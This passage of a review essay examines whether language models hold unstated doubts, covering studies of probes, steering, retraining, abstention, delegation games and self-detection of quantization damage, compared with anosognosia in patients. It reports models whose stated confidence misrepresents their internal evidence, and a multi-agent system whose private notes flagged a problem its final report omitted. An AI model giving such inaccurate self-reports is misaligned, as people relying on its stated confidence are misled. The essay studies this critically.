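Miao and Ungar therefore ran further checks using several directions each for accuracy and confidence. The strongest correlation between the two sets of readings was 0.40, and in most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. When they removed ten accuracy directions from the activations, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. This is better evidence than the cosine similarity that accuracy and confidence are separate.

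Some of this separation follows from the model's behaviour. If the model's stated confidence is only weakly related to its accuracy, a probe that predicts confidence well and one that predicts accuracy well cannot agree closely. The geometry shows that the mismatch exists inside the model, but not how it arose.

### Solving and rating in the same prompt

Miao and Ungar also used a simpler method to find a confidence direction and an accuracy direction. They subtracted the average activations for low-confidence questions from those for high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy. With the confidence-only prompt, the two directions were partly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to +0.26 at layer 21. With the joint prompt, they were opposed, with a cosine similarity reaching −0.63 at layer 15.

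They call this the reasoning contamination effect. They suggest that hard problems produce strong effort-related activity, which the model treats as a sign of engagement, so its confidence rises on the problems it is most likely to get wrong.

The experiment does not test this explanation well. The joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations were recorded before the model wrote either, so written reasoning could not have affected them. At most, they reflect preparation for solving the problem. The confidence-only prompt also ended with the word "Confidence:", where the next token should be the rating, while the joint prompt ended with instructions on how to format the answer. The last token may therefore have served a different purpose in each prompt. Ending both prompts with the same words would show how much of the reversal this difference explains.

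Miao and Ungar report that accuracy and confidence were separate in all three model families they tested, but they show the detailed geometry only for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. All their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and they leave open whether larger models behave the same way.

### Where the stated number comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, researchers at Google DeepMind traced how a model produces the confidence number it states. They examined whether the model works out its confidence only when asked, or evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves the result later.

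Most of their experiments used Gemma 3 27B, which answered trivia questions and then chose a confidence category. They concentrated on the line break right after the answer and the colon just before the confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so any evaluation already present at the line break cannot be a response to the request for a rating, which comes later.

They used several methods to change the activations at these two points:

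- Steering, or adding a chosen direction to the activations, raised or lowered the stated confidence at both points. It worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the line break and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. It had no effect one token after the line break.
- Replacing the activations for the answer with averages made the confidence collapse. Restoring only the activations at the line break brought part of it back.
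- Copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same.

The researchers also blocked the colon from drawing on earlier parts of the text. Blocking access to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of trials, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, blocking access to the line break changed it in up to 21%. This supports storage and retrieval, but blocking left most ratings unchanged, so the number probably has other routes as well. The researchers call retrieval the dominant route but not the only one.

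The stored evaluation contains more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on log-probabilities combined explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Gemma's stated confidence was also fairly informative, with an AUROC of 0.71, so in this larger model a good deal of information about likely errors reaches its stated confidence.

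The same experiments also show that a probe can find information the model does not use. The researchers could read correctness and confidence from activations at several points where steering had no effect on the stated confidence.

### A push towards high confidence

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that make it overconfident. They had Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B answer a question and then rate their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, they replaced it with the right one, kept the rest of the text the same, and compared how strongly the model preferred high numbers over low ones in the two versions.

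In some cases the models were less confident in the right answer than they had been in their own wrong one. Zhao and colleagues used these cases to search for the connections responsible. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total in either model, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. When the researchers tried other answers, this circuit responded to whatever answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether it was right.

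These findings are compatible with the stored evaluation in Gemma. A model could evaluate its answer, retrieve the result and then raise it. Raising every result by the same amount would make the model overconfident but preserve how it ranks its answers, unless several of them reached the 100% limit. If three answers deserve 40%, 60% and 80% and the model adds 50 points to each, it will state 90%, 100% and 100%, which hides the difference between the last two.

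Weakening the circuit improved calibration. On questions about little-known facts, steering reduced ECE from 0.492 to 0.111 in Qwen and from 0.570 to as low as 0.020 in Llama. But at the setting with the lowest ECE, Llama's Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, was 0.161, worse than the 0.146 at a milder setting with an ECE of 0.063. The stronger steering had probably removed some of the useful differences in confidence between answers along with the overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues say the circuit is only part of the system that estimates confidence.

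Training a model as a chat assistant may strengthen the push. In Miao and Ungar's tests, the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B stated about 88% on average without steering, compared with roughly 45% to 67% for the base versions. The chat version of Mistral-7B stated only 63%, within the range for its base version.

### Which information a model can put into words

A model may also use information that is not in a form it can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word-like token in a model's vocabulary, they found the direction in the activations that most directly makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They call combinations of a few of these directions the J-space.

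In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The direction for "Soccer" was active just before the answer. When they replaced it with the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

The researchers then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variation. When they swapped one concept for another using only this part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped only the rest, at the same strength, this happened in 5% of trials. This smaller effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

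A second experiment showed that the question a model is asked affects what enters this space. The model read a passage written in the past tense. When asked to predict the next word, it chose one in the right tense, but "past" never appeared among the active J-space words. When asked when the events took place, the word did appear. The model used the tense in both cases but represented it in a reportable form only when the question was about time.

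Information about a likely error could likewise affect later processing, and a probe might detect it, without anything like "wrong" or "unsure" entering the J-space. It would then resemble the information in one of McGlynn and Schacter's disconnected modules, except that in a language model the connection may never have formed.

These experiments do not establish this for confidence. They used concepts that a single token can name, and a 70% chance of being right has no such name. A direct test would be to find an accuracy direction like Miao and Ungar's in the same model and measure how much of it lies inside the J-space. (Whether such a space would make a model conscious is a separate question, which Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, take up from the perspective of neuroscience.)

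### The wording of the question

If a model simply read its confidence off one internal estimate, different ways of asking should give similar answers. But the three formats that Ghosh and colleagues used gave barely related results. In the format that let the model answer or pass, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one −2 and a pass 0. For a model with a probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when

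p − 2(1 − p) > 0, that is, p > 2/3

A model that is 90% confident should therefore always answer. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

The scale matters too. When Ghosh and colleagues gave the base version of Qwen2.5-7B five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", it almost always used one of the two at the ends.

Miao and Ungar deliberately changed the wording of their prompt by adding notes, such as an instruction to be "very cautious". They tuned these notes in a pilot study to produce average confidence from 10–20% to 95–100%. This is weaker evidence of instability than Ghosh and colleagues' results, because a model that gives low numbers when told to be cautious may just be following instructions. Ghosh and colleagues' formats did not tell the model how confident to be.

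Blindsight research had a similar problem. The patient GY reported many more targets when researchers asked whether he was aware of them instead of whether he saw them. In both cases, a single report is a poor measure of what information is available. Even if a probe does better than one badly chosen question, another question might do as well as the probe.

### Steering the report with a probe

If the model's stated confidence is wrong because a connection is missing, supplying the connection should fix it. Miao and Ungar tested this by using a probe to estimate the model's chance of solving each problem. They then steered the activations along the confidence direction by the amount that would, on average, make the model state that estimate. On mathematics problems, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 35.1 to 3.3 percentage points in Mistral-7B, from 14.9 to 3.7 in Llama-3.1-8B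 and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen2.5-7B.

This confirms that the confidence direction controls the number and that the probe's estimate is good enough to be useful. It is weaker evidence about why the model doesn't connect the two itself, because the researchers made the connection for it. They could have used the same method to make the model state any other number, such as the temperature outside. Their published comparison also lacks a baseline that sets every rating to the model's average accuracy, which can give a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones.

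### Retraining the model to state the signal

Retraining is a harder test, because the model must then state its confidence without a probe. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, the researchers had a model answer trivia questions, scored each answer with a probe and replaced the model's stated confidence with the probe's score. For example, the model named York as the first British European City of Culture with 85% confidence. The right answer is Glasgow, and the probe gave York 66%, so the training text became "York, 66". They then trained the base version of the same model on 10,000 such texts.

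On three datasets not used in training, Qwen3-14B's ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. When the researchers repeated the training without changing the confidence numbers, the ECE was 0.522, so the improvement came from the probe's scores. The AUROC also rose from 0.715 to 0.783, and rescaling the stated numbers could not have raised it. The best rescaling they tried gave an ECE of 0.274 on the new datasets.

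The researchers also trained a model on how often it had actually answered each question correctly. These labels were more accurate than the probe's scores, but the model trained on them was less well calibrated on new datasets (ECE 0.227). The researchers suggest that the probe's scores are easier to learn because they come from the model's own activations. This supports the idea that the model has a signal it could report but normally does not.

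The model mostly learned to report which questions it could answer, rather than which of its answers were wrong. Giving every answer to a question the same average score worked slightly better than scoring each answer separately, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.099. Training the model's stated confidence directly on whether its answers were right ranked answers on the new datasets even better (an AUROC of 0.815), so this kind of improvement doesn't require a probe.

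Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, also trained a model without a probe. The model stated a confidence p after its answer and received a reward of 2p − p² if it was right and −p² if it was wrong. If its real chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2qp − p²

which is highest when p equals q. At a real chance of 30%, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating 90% costs 0.27. After training, the ECE had fallen from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy had hardly changed (34.5% to 35.8%).

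Guo and colleagues argue that this training sharpened a structure the model already had. The original model had favoured high numbers for right and wrong answers alike. Training changed the activations little overall, but in the last layers low-confidence errors now led to low numbers. They also trained a model to write a marker of uncertainty during its reasoning, which raised the share of wrong answers with a marker from 38% to 59%. This second kind of training changed the late layers much more, so it may have built a new structure.

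### A failed attempt and its rescue

Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, set out the plan for a similar test before collecting the data. Gemma 3 4B gave nearly every trivia answer the highest confidence, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A probe on a middle layer reached 0.837, so the stated confidence could have been much more accurate.

Cacioli had the model answer each training question ten times and turned the number of right answers into a confidence rating, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan allowed training only on questions where the model's most common answer was right. The AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the plan, the project should have stopped.

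The filter had removed almost every example of low confidence, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether a hidden signal was available to report. When Cacioli included all 2,000 questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A model trained on the same ratings in shuffled order reached only 0.501, so learning the format does not explain the improvement.

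This second result is weaker evidence than a planned one, because Cacioli changed the method after seeing the first result and tested only one training run of one model. The model also used the rating scale crudely, rating almost every answer either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated 5% and 77% of those it rated 95%. Accuracy was again about 7.5 percentage points lower than before training, so training had changed the model's answers as well as its confidence.

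The retraining results show that models can learn to state more informative confidence, but they do not show that models do this by using the signal a probe had found. A model could instead learn from the training examples which kinds of question it tends to get wrong. Researchers could check by removing the accuracy directions from the activations of both the original and the retrained model. If training had connected those directions to the stated confidence, removing them should make that confidence much less informative in the retrained model but have little effect in the original.

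## Do models act on doubts they do not state?

A model's activations can contain information about a likely error that its stated confidence does not reflect, and this information might still affect what the model does next. Some stroke patients say they will lift a tray with both hands but then reach for the middle, as someone using one hand would. Similarly, the models that Ghosh and colleagues tested sometimes stated high confidence in an answer and then declined to give it. But a model that declined at random would do this too, so declining suggests hidden doubt only if the model mainly declines questions it would get wrong.

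*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes monitoring (assessing one's own work) from control (using that assessment to decide what to do). A model may represent how good its answer is without reliably acting on it, so the evidence for the two differs in strength. Researchers can test for something like monitoring with probes and for control by examining the model's choices.

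### Answer first, decide later

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) adapted an experiment on rodents. The animal smells a mixture of two odours and goes left or right depending on which is stronger. It then either waits for a delayed reward, which is a sign of confidence, or leaves to start again.

In the version for language models, the model first answers a multiple-choice question. In a separate request, it then rates its confidence in that answer using ten labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Finally, the model receives the question and its answer again and writes A to show the answer to a user or B to abstain. The earlier requests do not mention this choice. The standard instructions are to be cautious and to abstain if no option is clearly correct.

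Kumaran compared these ratings with the probability the model gave to its chosen option, calculated from token log-probabilities and rescaled using separate questions to better match the model's accuracy. Four models answered factual questions with four options and harder science problems with ten, without writing out any reasoning first. Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model later gave from those it withheld.

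Across both sets of questions, token probability separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and the ratings with 0.53 to 0.65. These are the results for the factual questions:

| Model | Rating: right or wrong | Rating: give or abstain | Token probability: right or wrong | Token probability: give or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
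| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The ratings predicted abstention better than they predicted correctness for every model on both sets of questions, by 0.05 to 0.26. For token probability, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.14 and exceeded 0.05 in only two of the eight cases.

The models' choices to abstain did not separate wrong answers from right ones very well. On the factual questions, GPT-4o withheld 85% of its wrong answers but also 65% of its right ones. Gemma 4 withheld 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. When Kumaran removed the cautionary wording, GPT-4o's overall abstention rate fell from 72% to 35%, but the ratings still predicted abstention better than they predicted correctness.

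The same was true of four models that reason at length before answering. Their ratings predicted abstention better than token probability did in 15 of 16 cases, typically by about 0.16. But token probability was a poor guide in these models, and the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare them. Kumaran suggests that the uncertainty is spread over the whole chain of reasoning, so little remains by the time the model writes its answer. Token probability is therefore better evidence than the rating mainly in models that answer at once.

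### Subtracting the evidence from the rating

The higher AUROC for abstention does not by itself show that ratings measure anything other than the chance of being right. If a model abstains whenever its estimate of that chance falls below a threshold, the estimate will predict abstention very well, but how well it predicts correctness will depend on its accuracy.

To find out whether the ratings contain something else, Kumaran subtracted the part that token probability could predict:

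remainder = rating − (a + b × token probability)

where a linear regression supplies a and b. Suppose that answers with a token probability of 0.6 usually get a rating of 0.7. If the model rates one of them 0.85, the remainder is 0.15. Across the eight cases, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.64 for abstention and 0.49, about chance, for correctness. Kumaran concludes that the ratings partly express how ready the model is to stand behind its answer.

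But the same result could occur if the rating were just a poor estimate of correctness. Kumaran assumes that if the rating were only a noisy estimate, the remainder would predict neither abstention nor correctness. This is true of errors that arise only as the model writes the rating. If the model misjudges its chance of being right and bases both the rating and the choice of whether to abstain on that misjudgment, the remainder will predict abstention but not correctness.

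Changing the penalty for a mistake before asking for the rating could separate these explanations. A model's readiness to answer should fall when the penalty is larger, but its estimate of whether the answer is right should stay the same.

The subtraction can also hide information about correctness in the ratings. When asked for a number from 0 to 100 on the science problems, Gemma 4 wrote 100 in 98.6% of its valid replies. If every rating is the same, subtracting a share of the token probability leaves a remainder that ranks answers in the reverse order of token probability. The remainder's AUROC for correctness was 0.215, close to 1 minus the 0.79 for token probability itself. Kumaran treats this case as degenerate, but any scale with ten labels also produces many ties. These ties may partly explain why the remainder's AUROC fell below 0.5 in several other cases, which Kumaran interprets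 as a real reversal.

### Doubts missing from the rating

Kumaran also did the reverse subtraction, removing the rating from the token probability. The remaining evidence about the answer, which the rating did not reflect, still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.63. These models therefore seem to act on some doubts they do not state.

The effect varied between models, with an AUROC on the factual questions of 0.78 for GPT-4o but only 0.53 for Gemma 4. A scale with ten labels could miss some doubt because it is coarse, but this probably doesn't explain most of GPT-4o's result, because subtracting its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 instead left an AUROC of 0.77. The effect was also fairly small overall. When Kumaran used the labels, the numbers and token probability together to predict abstention, token probability alone accounted for a median of 11% of the variation they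 explained, while 45% was shared among the measures.

In an earlier paper by Kumaran and others, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model was tested in 1,000 trials. It abstained more often as its calibrated confidence fell, but it tended to keep answering until that confidence was below about 39%. The model could therefore have a milder doubt and still answer, just as Ramachandran's choice between $5 and $2 prizes could not reveal a patient's mild doubt about an arm.

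### Can researchers predict the choice before the question?

Kumaran tested whether the two Gemma models' activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted the choice to abstain or not. In Gemma 4, a probe trained to predict correctness reached an AUROC of 0.66, and a probe trained to predict the later choice reached 0.94. The ratings, the numbers and token probability together predicted the choice with an AUROC of about 0.82. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity −0.01). The choice probe's readings also fell into two clusters. The smaller cluster held 15.7% of the trials, close to the 15.3% on which the model abstained.

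The model may in effect have settled the choice already. Alternatively, the probe may have predicted the choice from features of the question, the options and the answer, since the choice depends on all three and the model had read them by then. Kumaran compared these results with activations at the end of the question, where the choice probe reached only 0.68. That point comes before both the options and the answer, so the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference. Recording activations between the options and the answer would show this.

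Steering gives better evidence that the model uses this information. Kumaran subtracted average activations, as Miao and Ungar had done, to find one direction for stated confidence in Gemma 4 and another for token probability. The two directions were partly aligned, with cosine similarities of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers that mattered most, so Kumaran removed the shared part from each and added what was left to the activations just before the model chose A or B.

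Steering Gemma 4 towards low stated confidence made it abstain more often on 200 new questions. Steering it towards high stated confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because it already rarely abstained. Steering along the token-probability direction also changed how often it abstained, so both kinds of information can affect whether it answers. Steering by the same amount in random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to confidence. In Gemma 3, the stated-confidence and token-probability directions were too similar (about 0.80) for Kumaran to separate them.

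### Why the contrast with the patients is not simple

CB, CF and DG, the best candidates for implicit awareness in the grasping task, acted in ways that did not match what they said. Kumaran's models mostly make later choices that match what they say. In this respect they are more like Ramachandran's patients, who denied the paralysis and then chose the two-handed task. However, the models' token probabilities contain evidence about the answer that their ratings largely leave out.

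The difference may come from the tests. A model that writes A or B after reading a question is giving a second verbal report, while the tea tray test has patients handle an object. The model's task is closer to the Errand Choice Test, in which patients say which of two tasks would be easier.

An action that the model takes for another purpose, such as looking up a fact or repeating a calculation, would be more like a grasp. A model that said it was certain but mainly rechecked its wrong answers would resemble CB. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) cites research that found that when models placed bets, used tools or faced a challenge from a user, their actions often contradicted the confidence they stated separately. To show hidden knowledge, though, the actions would also have to be better informed than the statements.

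### Leaving a question to a teammate

Other researchers borrow a method from animal studies instead of asking for a confidence rating. In those studies, an animal can skip a trial when it is unsure. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used a Delegate Game, in which a model answers each question itself or hands it to a teammate, with the goal of getting the most correct answers for the team. Before the game, the model sees how the teammate did on similar questions.

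A model that can predict which questions it will get wrong should be able to delegate them to a teammate and score higher than either would alone. Suppose the model gets 90% of one half of the questions right and 20% of the other half, while the teammate gets 60% of each half right. The model alone scores 55%. If it keeps the first half and delegates the second, the team scores 75%.

Of the 17 models, released between early 2024 and August 2025, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both scores, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the question sets. Many of the others were more likely to delegate questions they had got wrong in an earlier test than ones they had got right, but the relationship was weak, with a correlation never above 0.3 after Ackerman allowed for topic, length and other signs of difficulty. Delegation correlated more strongly, at up to nearly 0.5, with how evenly the model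 had spread its probability over the answer options. This suggests that some models use a signal related to their output probabilities, but that the signal is not a very good guide to what they get wrong.

Models also used misleading clues. Several were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Some hardly delegated at all, even when the teammate had a perfect record. So when a model fails to delegate, that is weak evidence that it has no sign that it is likely to be wrong. More recent models generally did better, so these figures may understate what current models can do.

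In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, the model must change its answer to an earlier question without seeing that answer. It can do this reliably only if it can work out what it would answer. For comparison, he told the model that its answer had been lost and asked it to choose again. The best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a later benchmark, describes the evidence from both games as limited and dependent on context.

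A model could score well in the Delegate Game without judging its own uncertainty. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection. The task must require information about the model's internal states that the input alone does not provide, and the model must represent something about those states, such as that it was guessing. Similar objections arose in the animal research. An animal may skip a trial because the stimulus is hard to classify, without representing its own uncertainty. Singh and colleagues say that progress in the animal research eventually required evidence from the brain as well as behaviour.

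Ackerman's controls partly address the first condition, although they may have missed some clue in the wording. As for the second, a model might choose "delegate" simply because it has only a weak preference among the possible answers. Ackerman found that models could also succeed when they wrote only their decision to answer or delegate, so direct competition between the answers and "delegate" is not the whole explanation. But a weak preference could still affect the decision earlier.

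The second condition matters less for the comparison with the patients, because CB's grip would count as implicit awareness whether or not he represented his own uncertainty. The bigger limitation is that the model in the Delegate Game never denies having doubts. To find unstated doubt, Ackerman would also have to ask the model how confident it was and look for questions that it delegated despite claiming to know the answer.

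### A fault in the notes but not in the report

A system made of several copies of a model may also record a problem in one place and omit it in another. Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, gave models contracts and technical specifications containing pairs of contradictory clauses. One contract, for example, required arbitration for all disputes in one section and a Tokyo court for disputes over termination in another. Either one model reviewed the whole document, or five copies each reviewed some sections and the system combined their work into one report.

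Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning found 77% of the contradictions when it worked alone, but 26% when five copies split the work. The section labels in the copies' instructions did not match the documents. Fukui corrected the labels and repeated the test without extended reasoning, and the rate still fell, from 88% for one copy to 15% for five.

During each review, Fukui also asked every copy about its internal state on a private channel. In one run, the final report mentioned none of the four contradictions in a contract, but one copy had written privately that the contract was "not balanced". Another had written that the terms looked mutual but favoured one side, and that this showed only when several sections were read together. Fukui, a psychiatrist, compares this to anosodiaphoria, in which a patient acknowledges a deficit but seems indifferent to it. He rejects the comparison with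 anosognosia because he thinks the model had recognised the fault.

The copies probably had not recognised the fault missing from the report. A one-sided contract can be consistent, and in none of the private notes that Fukui quotes does a copy point out that two clauses cannot both hold. The copies may have noticed the unfairness but missed the contradictions.

There is also no estimate of how often this happens. Fukui presents a few complete transcripts and tried to count similar cases with an automated judge, but at most about half of the judge's flags were correct. Even a clear case would differ from denial, because the fault was in a contract and not in the model's own abilities. The notes also came from separate copies of the model, so an observation could fail to reach the report without any copy denying it.

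### Confident captures in a chess game

Joshi studied the confidence models state as they act, using a chess variant in which each player can secretly move royal status from one piece to another. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece 62 times after giving its square a probability of at least 50%, and it was right once. At captures, the model had a Brier score of 0.145 (lower is better), while a guess that treated all the opponent's remaining pieces as equally likely scored 0.020. The game's rules cannot explain much of the result. A correct capture ends the game while wrong ones can accumulate, but the model made only 62 such captures in 80 games, less than one per game on average.

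Other models did better, on small samples. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. According to Joshi, another benchmark had already ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the worst calibrated of 15 models, so its score is weak evidence about models in general.

The result shows that the model was severely overconfident, but not that it had any hidden doubt. Once the players could move royal status, no method that Joshi tested reliably beat treating every possible location of the royal piece as equally likely, so the model may have had little useful information to register.

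The model's stated beliefs also showed little connection with its captures. In the 91 captures where it had named at least two possible squares, it took a piece on one of them 26% of the time, close to the 29% expected by chance. This does not contradict Kumaran's results, because players capture pieces for many reasons, whereas Kumaran's models were deciding whether to give the answer they had rated.

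In one game, the model gave two squares a 70% and a 20% probability of holding the royal piece and gave a third square none. It then captured the piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won. This game alone is not evidence that the model knew more than it could say, though it may look that way. Evidence of hidden knowledge would require that pieces the model had ruled out turned out to be royal more often than chance would predict.

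## Can a model tell that it has been damaged?

A model's doubt about a trivia answer or a chess move concerns only that answer or move, whereas a paralysed arm stays paralysed whatever the patient does. To get closer to the clinical case, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, gave four open models a lasting impairment and then asked them about it.

### A deficit of known size

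They impaired the models with quantization, which people normally use to save memory. A model's weights are the fixed numbers it multiplies its activations by, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits 16. If the 16 values available to a group of weights run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.337 becomes 0.3. With eight bits covering the same range, it becomes about 0.335.

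Izawa and colleagues used three rounding methods. Round-to-nearest (RTN) picks the closest available value, as in the example. GPTQ and AWQ also run sample text through the model to limit the harm that rounding does. The researchers kept the original 16-bit version of each model, so they could compare it with its damaged copies on the same questions, which no clinician can do with a stroke patient.

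They also measured the damage. This table gives each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, and the change in points after quantization in groups of 128 weights:

| Version | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16-bit score | 61.6 | 47.0 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
| Change, 8-bit GPTQ | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Change, 8-bit AWQ | +0.3 | +0.1 | −18.8 | −0.1 |
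| Change, 8-bit RTN | +0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Change, 4-bit GPTQ | −0.3 | −4.3 | −2.8 | −1.3 |
| Change, 4-bit AWQ | −0.5 | −4.1 | −25.5 | −2.5 |
| Change, 4-bit RTN | −2.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −43.3 |

Most of the 8-bit versions have no measurable deficit on this exam, so a report of no deficit from one of them is close to accurate. The clearly impaired models are Gemma under AWQ and Qwen3-32B under 4-bit RTN. The 4-bit versions of Llama have smaller losses.

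### What the models reported

Izawa and colleagues asked each version whether anything inside it had been modified, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. They wrote 240 forms of each question, varying the wording and the order of the options, and collected three answers to each form. The models had to pick an option without reasoning first.

The 16-bit and 8-bit versions gave much the same answers. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B reported quantization more often, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed. The 4-bit answers also varied considerably with the quantization method. Izawa and colleagues attribute these shifts to severe loss of performance, not to awareness of it. A badly damaged model may choose different letters whatever the question.

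The researchers then had each version answer a benchmark question first, so that it had some of its own text to inspect. They took the idea from rehabilitation, where watching a video of themselves has helped some patients recognise their paralysis. The models did not improve consistently. But a video shows an arm failing to move, while a single answer from an 8-bit model may be no worse than the original model's answer.

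These results show that the models could not identify their own version, but they are weaker evidence of anosognosia. In an AHP interview, the examiner asks what the patient can do, and none of these questions were about what the model could do. A patient who cannot say which artery is blocked may still know that his arm is paralysed, and bit-width is more like the cause of a deficit than the deficit itself. Asking each version to predict its exam score would be a closer equivalent. If Qwen3-32B still predicted about 69% after its score had fallen by 43 points, that would look much more like a patient with a paralysed arm who says he can clap.

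### A clear trace inside, almost none in the text

Izawa and colleagues used GPTQ to make 8-bit and 4-bit versions of each 16-bit model, gave all three versions the same 3,000 prompts, and trained a linear probe to tell them apart from their activations. At the input layer, which quantization had not changed, the probe was right 33.3% of the time, which is chance. After the first quantized layer, it was right nearly 100% of the time when it read the last token of the prompt. Its accuracy fell in the final third of the layers but stayed above 80%.

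The researchers looked for a similar trace in the text by running the 16-bit model on answers from all three versions and fitting a classifier to its activations. Accuracy was just below 40%. For Gemma it was 47.6% on 4-bit answers, 36.7% on 16-bit answers and 29.8% on 8-bit answers. With 1,350 test answers, chance results would typically fall within about 1.3 points of 33%, so the text probably contains a slight trace of 4-bit quantization.

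The near-perfect internal result is less surprising than it sounds, because rounding changes the weights once and the same errors then affect every prompt. If all the prompts end with the same formatting token, as they usually do in chat models, the early activations at that token will be almost constant within each version of the model and slightly shifted between versions. A probe would easily find this shift even if it were harmless.

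### Training models to notice

Izawa and colleagues next tried to train the 16-bit versions of the models to recognise quantization from text. They used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Given a single text, the trained models identified the correct bit-width 35% to 39% of the time (chance is 33%). Given two texts to choose between, they were right 58% to 64% of the time (chance is 50%). Given one text from each version side by side, they were right on 61% to 63% of questions and identified the 4-bit text more than 85% of the time.

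A model would get about the same three-way result by recognising the 4-bit text and guessing between the other two, which gives (85 + 50 + 50)/3 ≈ 62%. The researchers discarded repetitive or broken outputs, which would have been the clearest signs of damage, so a model might do better on unfiltered text. But they also removed questions on which all three versions wrote the same thing, which made the task easier.

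In this experiment, an intact model judged the output of damaged ones. This is closer to asking a stroke patient about another patient in a wheelchair than to asking them about their own arm.

In a second experiment, the researchers attached the same LoRA weights to the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a model and trained them to answer questions about their own bit-width. All three versions received identical text, so only their internal states could reveal the answer. Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and reached 100% on the bit-width questions, including wordings not used in training. With three identical 16-bit models as a control, accuracy stayed at chance.

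But the skill was narrow. The 8-bit versions made with AWQ or RTN, which the training had not included, always answered "16-bit". Accuracy dropped sharply even when the researchers kept GPTQ and changed only the number of weights in each group. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not solve the problem. The models also failed to connect the label with its meaning. After training, even their intact 16-bit versions reported being "abnormal" or "quantized" more often.

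### Is the trace knowledge of an impairment?

The internal trace seems mostly to reflect which version of the model is running. The 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen3-8B lost 0.3 points on MMLU-Pro and gained 0.6 on a second benchmark, yet the probe distinguished it from the original almost perfectly. A signal of impairment should be weak when the model is barely impaired. It should also transfer between quantization methods that make the model worse at the same tasks.

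The models may still have a signal of impairment, because the probe's labels were bit-widths, not losses of ability. Researchers could look for one in Gemma, whose 8-bit GPTQ version lost 0.2 points while its 8-bit AWQ version lost 18.8. They could train a probe on other kinds of damage to Gemma, or on other models' losses if they first found a way to compare activations between models. A probe that detects impairment would distinguish the two versions, but one that detects bit-width would not, because both are 8-bit.

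Izawa and colleagues think that patients with AHP have damaged monitoring systems, whereas language models probably never developed them. The experiments fit that view, but all four models had between 8 and 32 billion parameters and answered without reasoning. A model that could work through a few problems and check the results might detect from its failures that it had become worse at them. Many patients do not learn about their deficit in this way.

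### Reporting an injected concept

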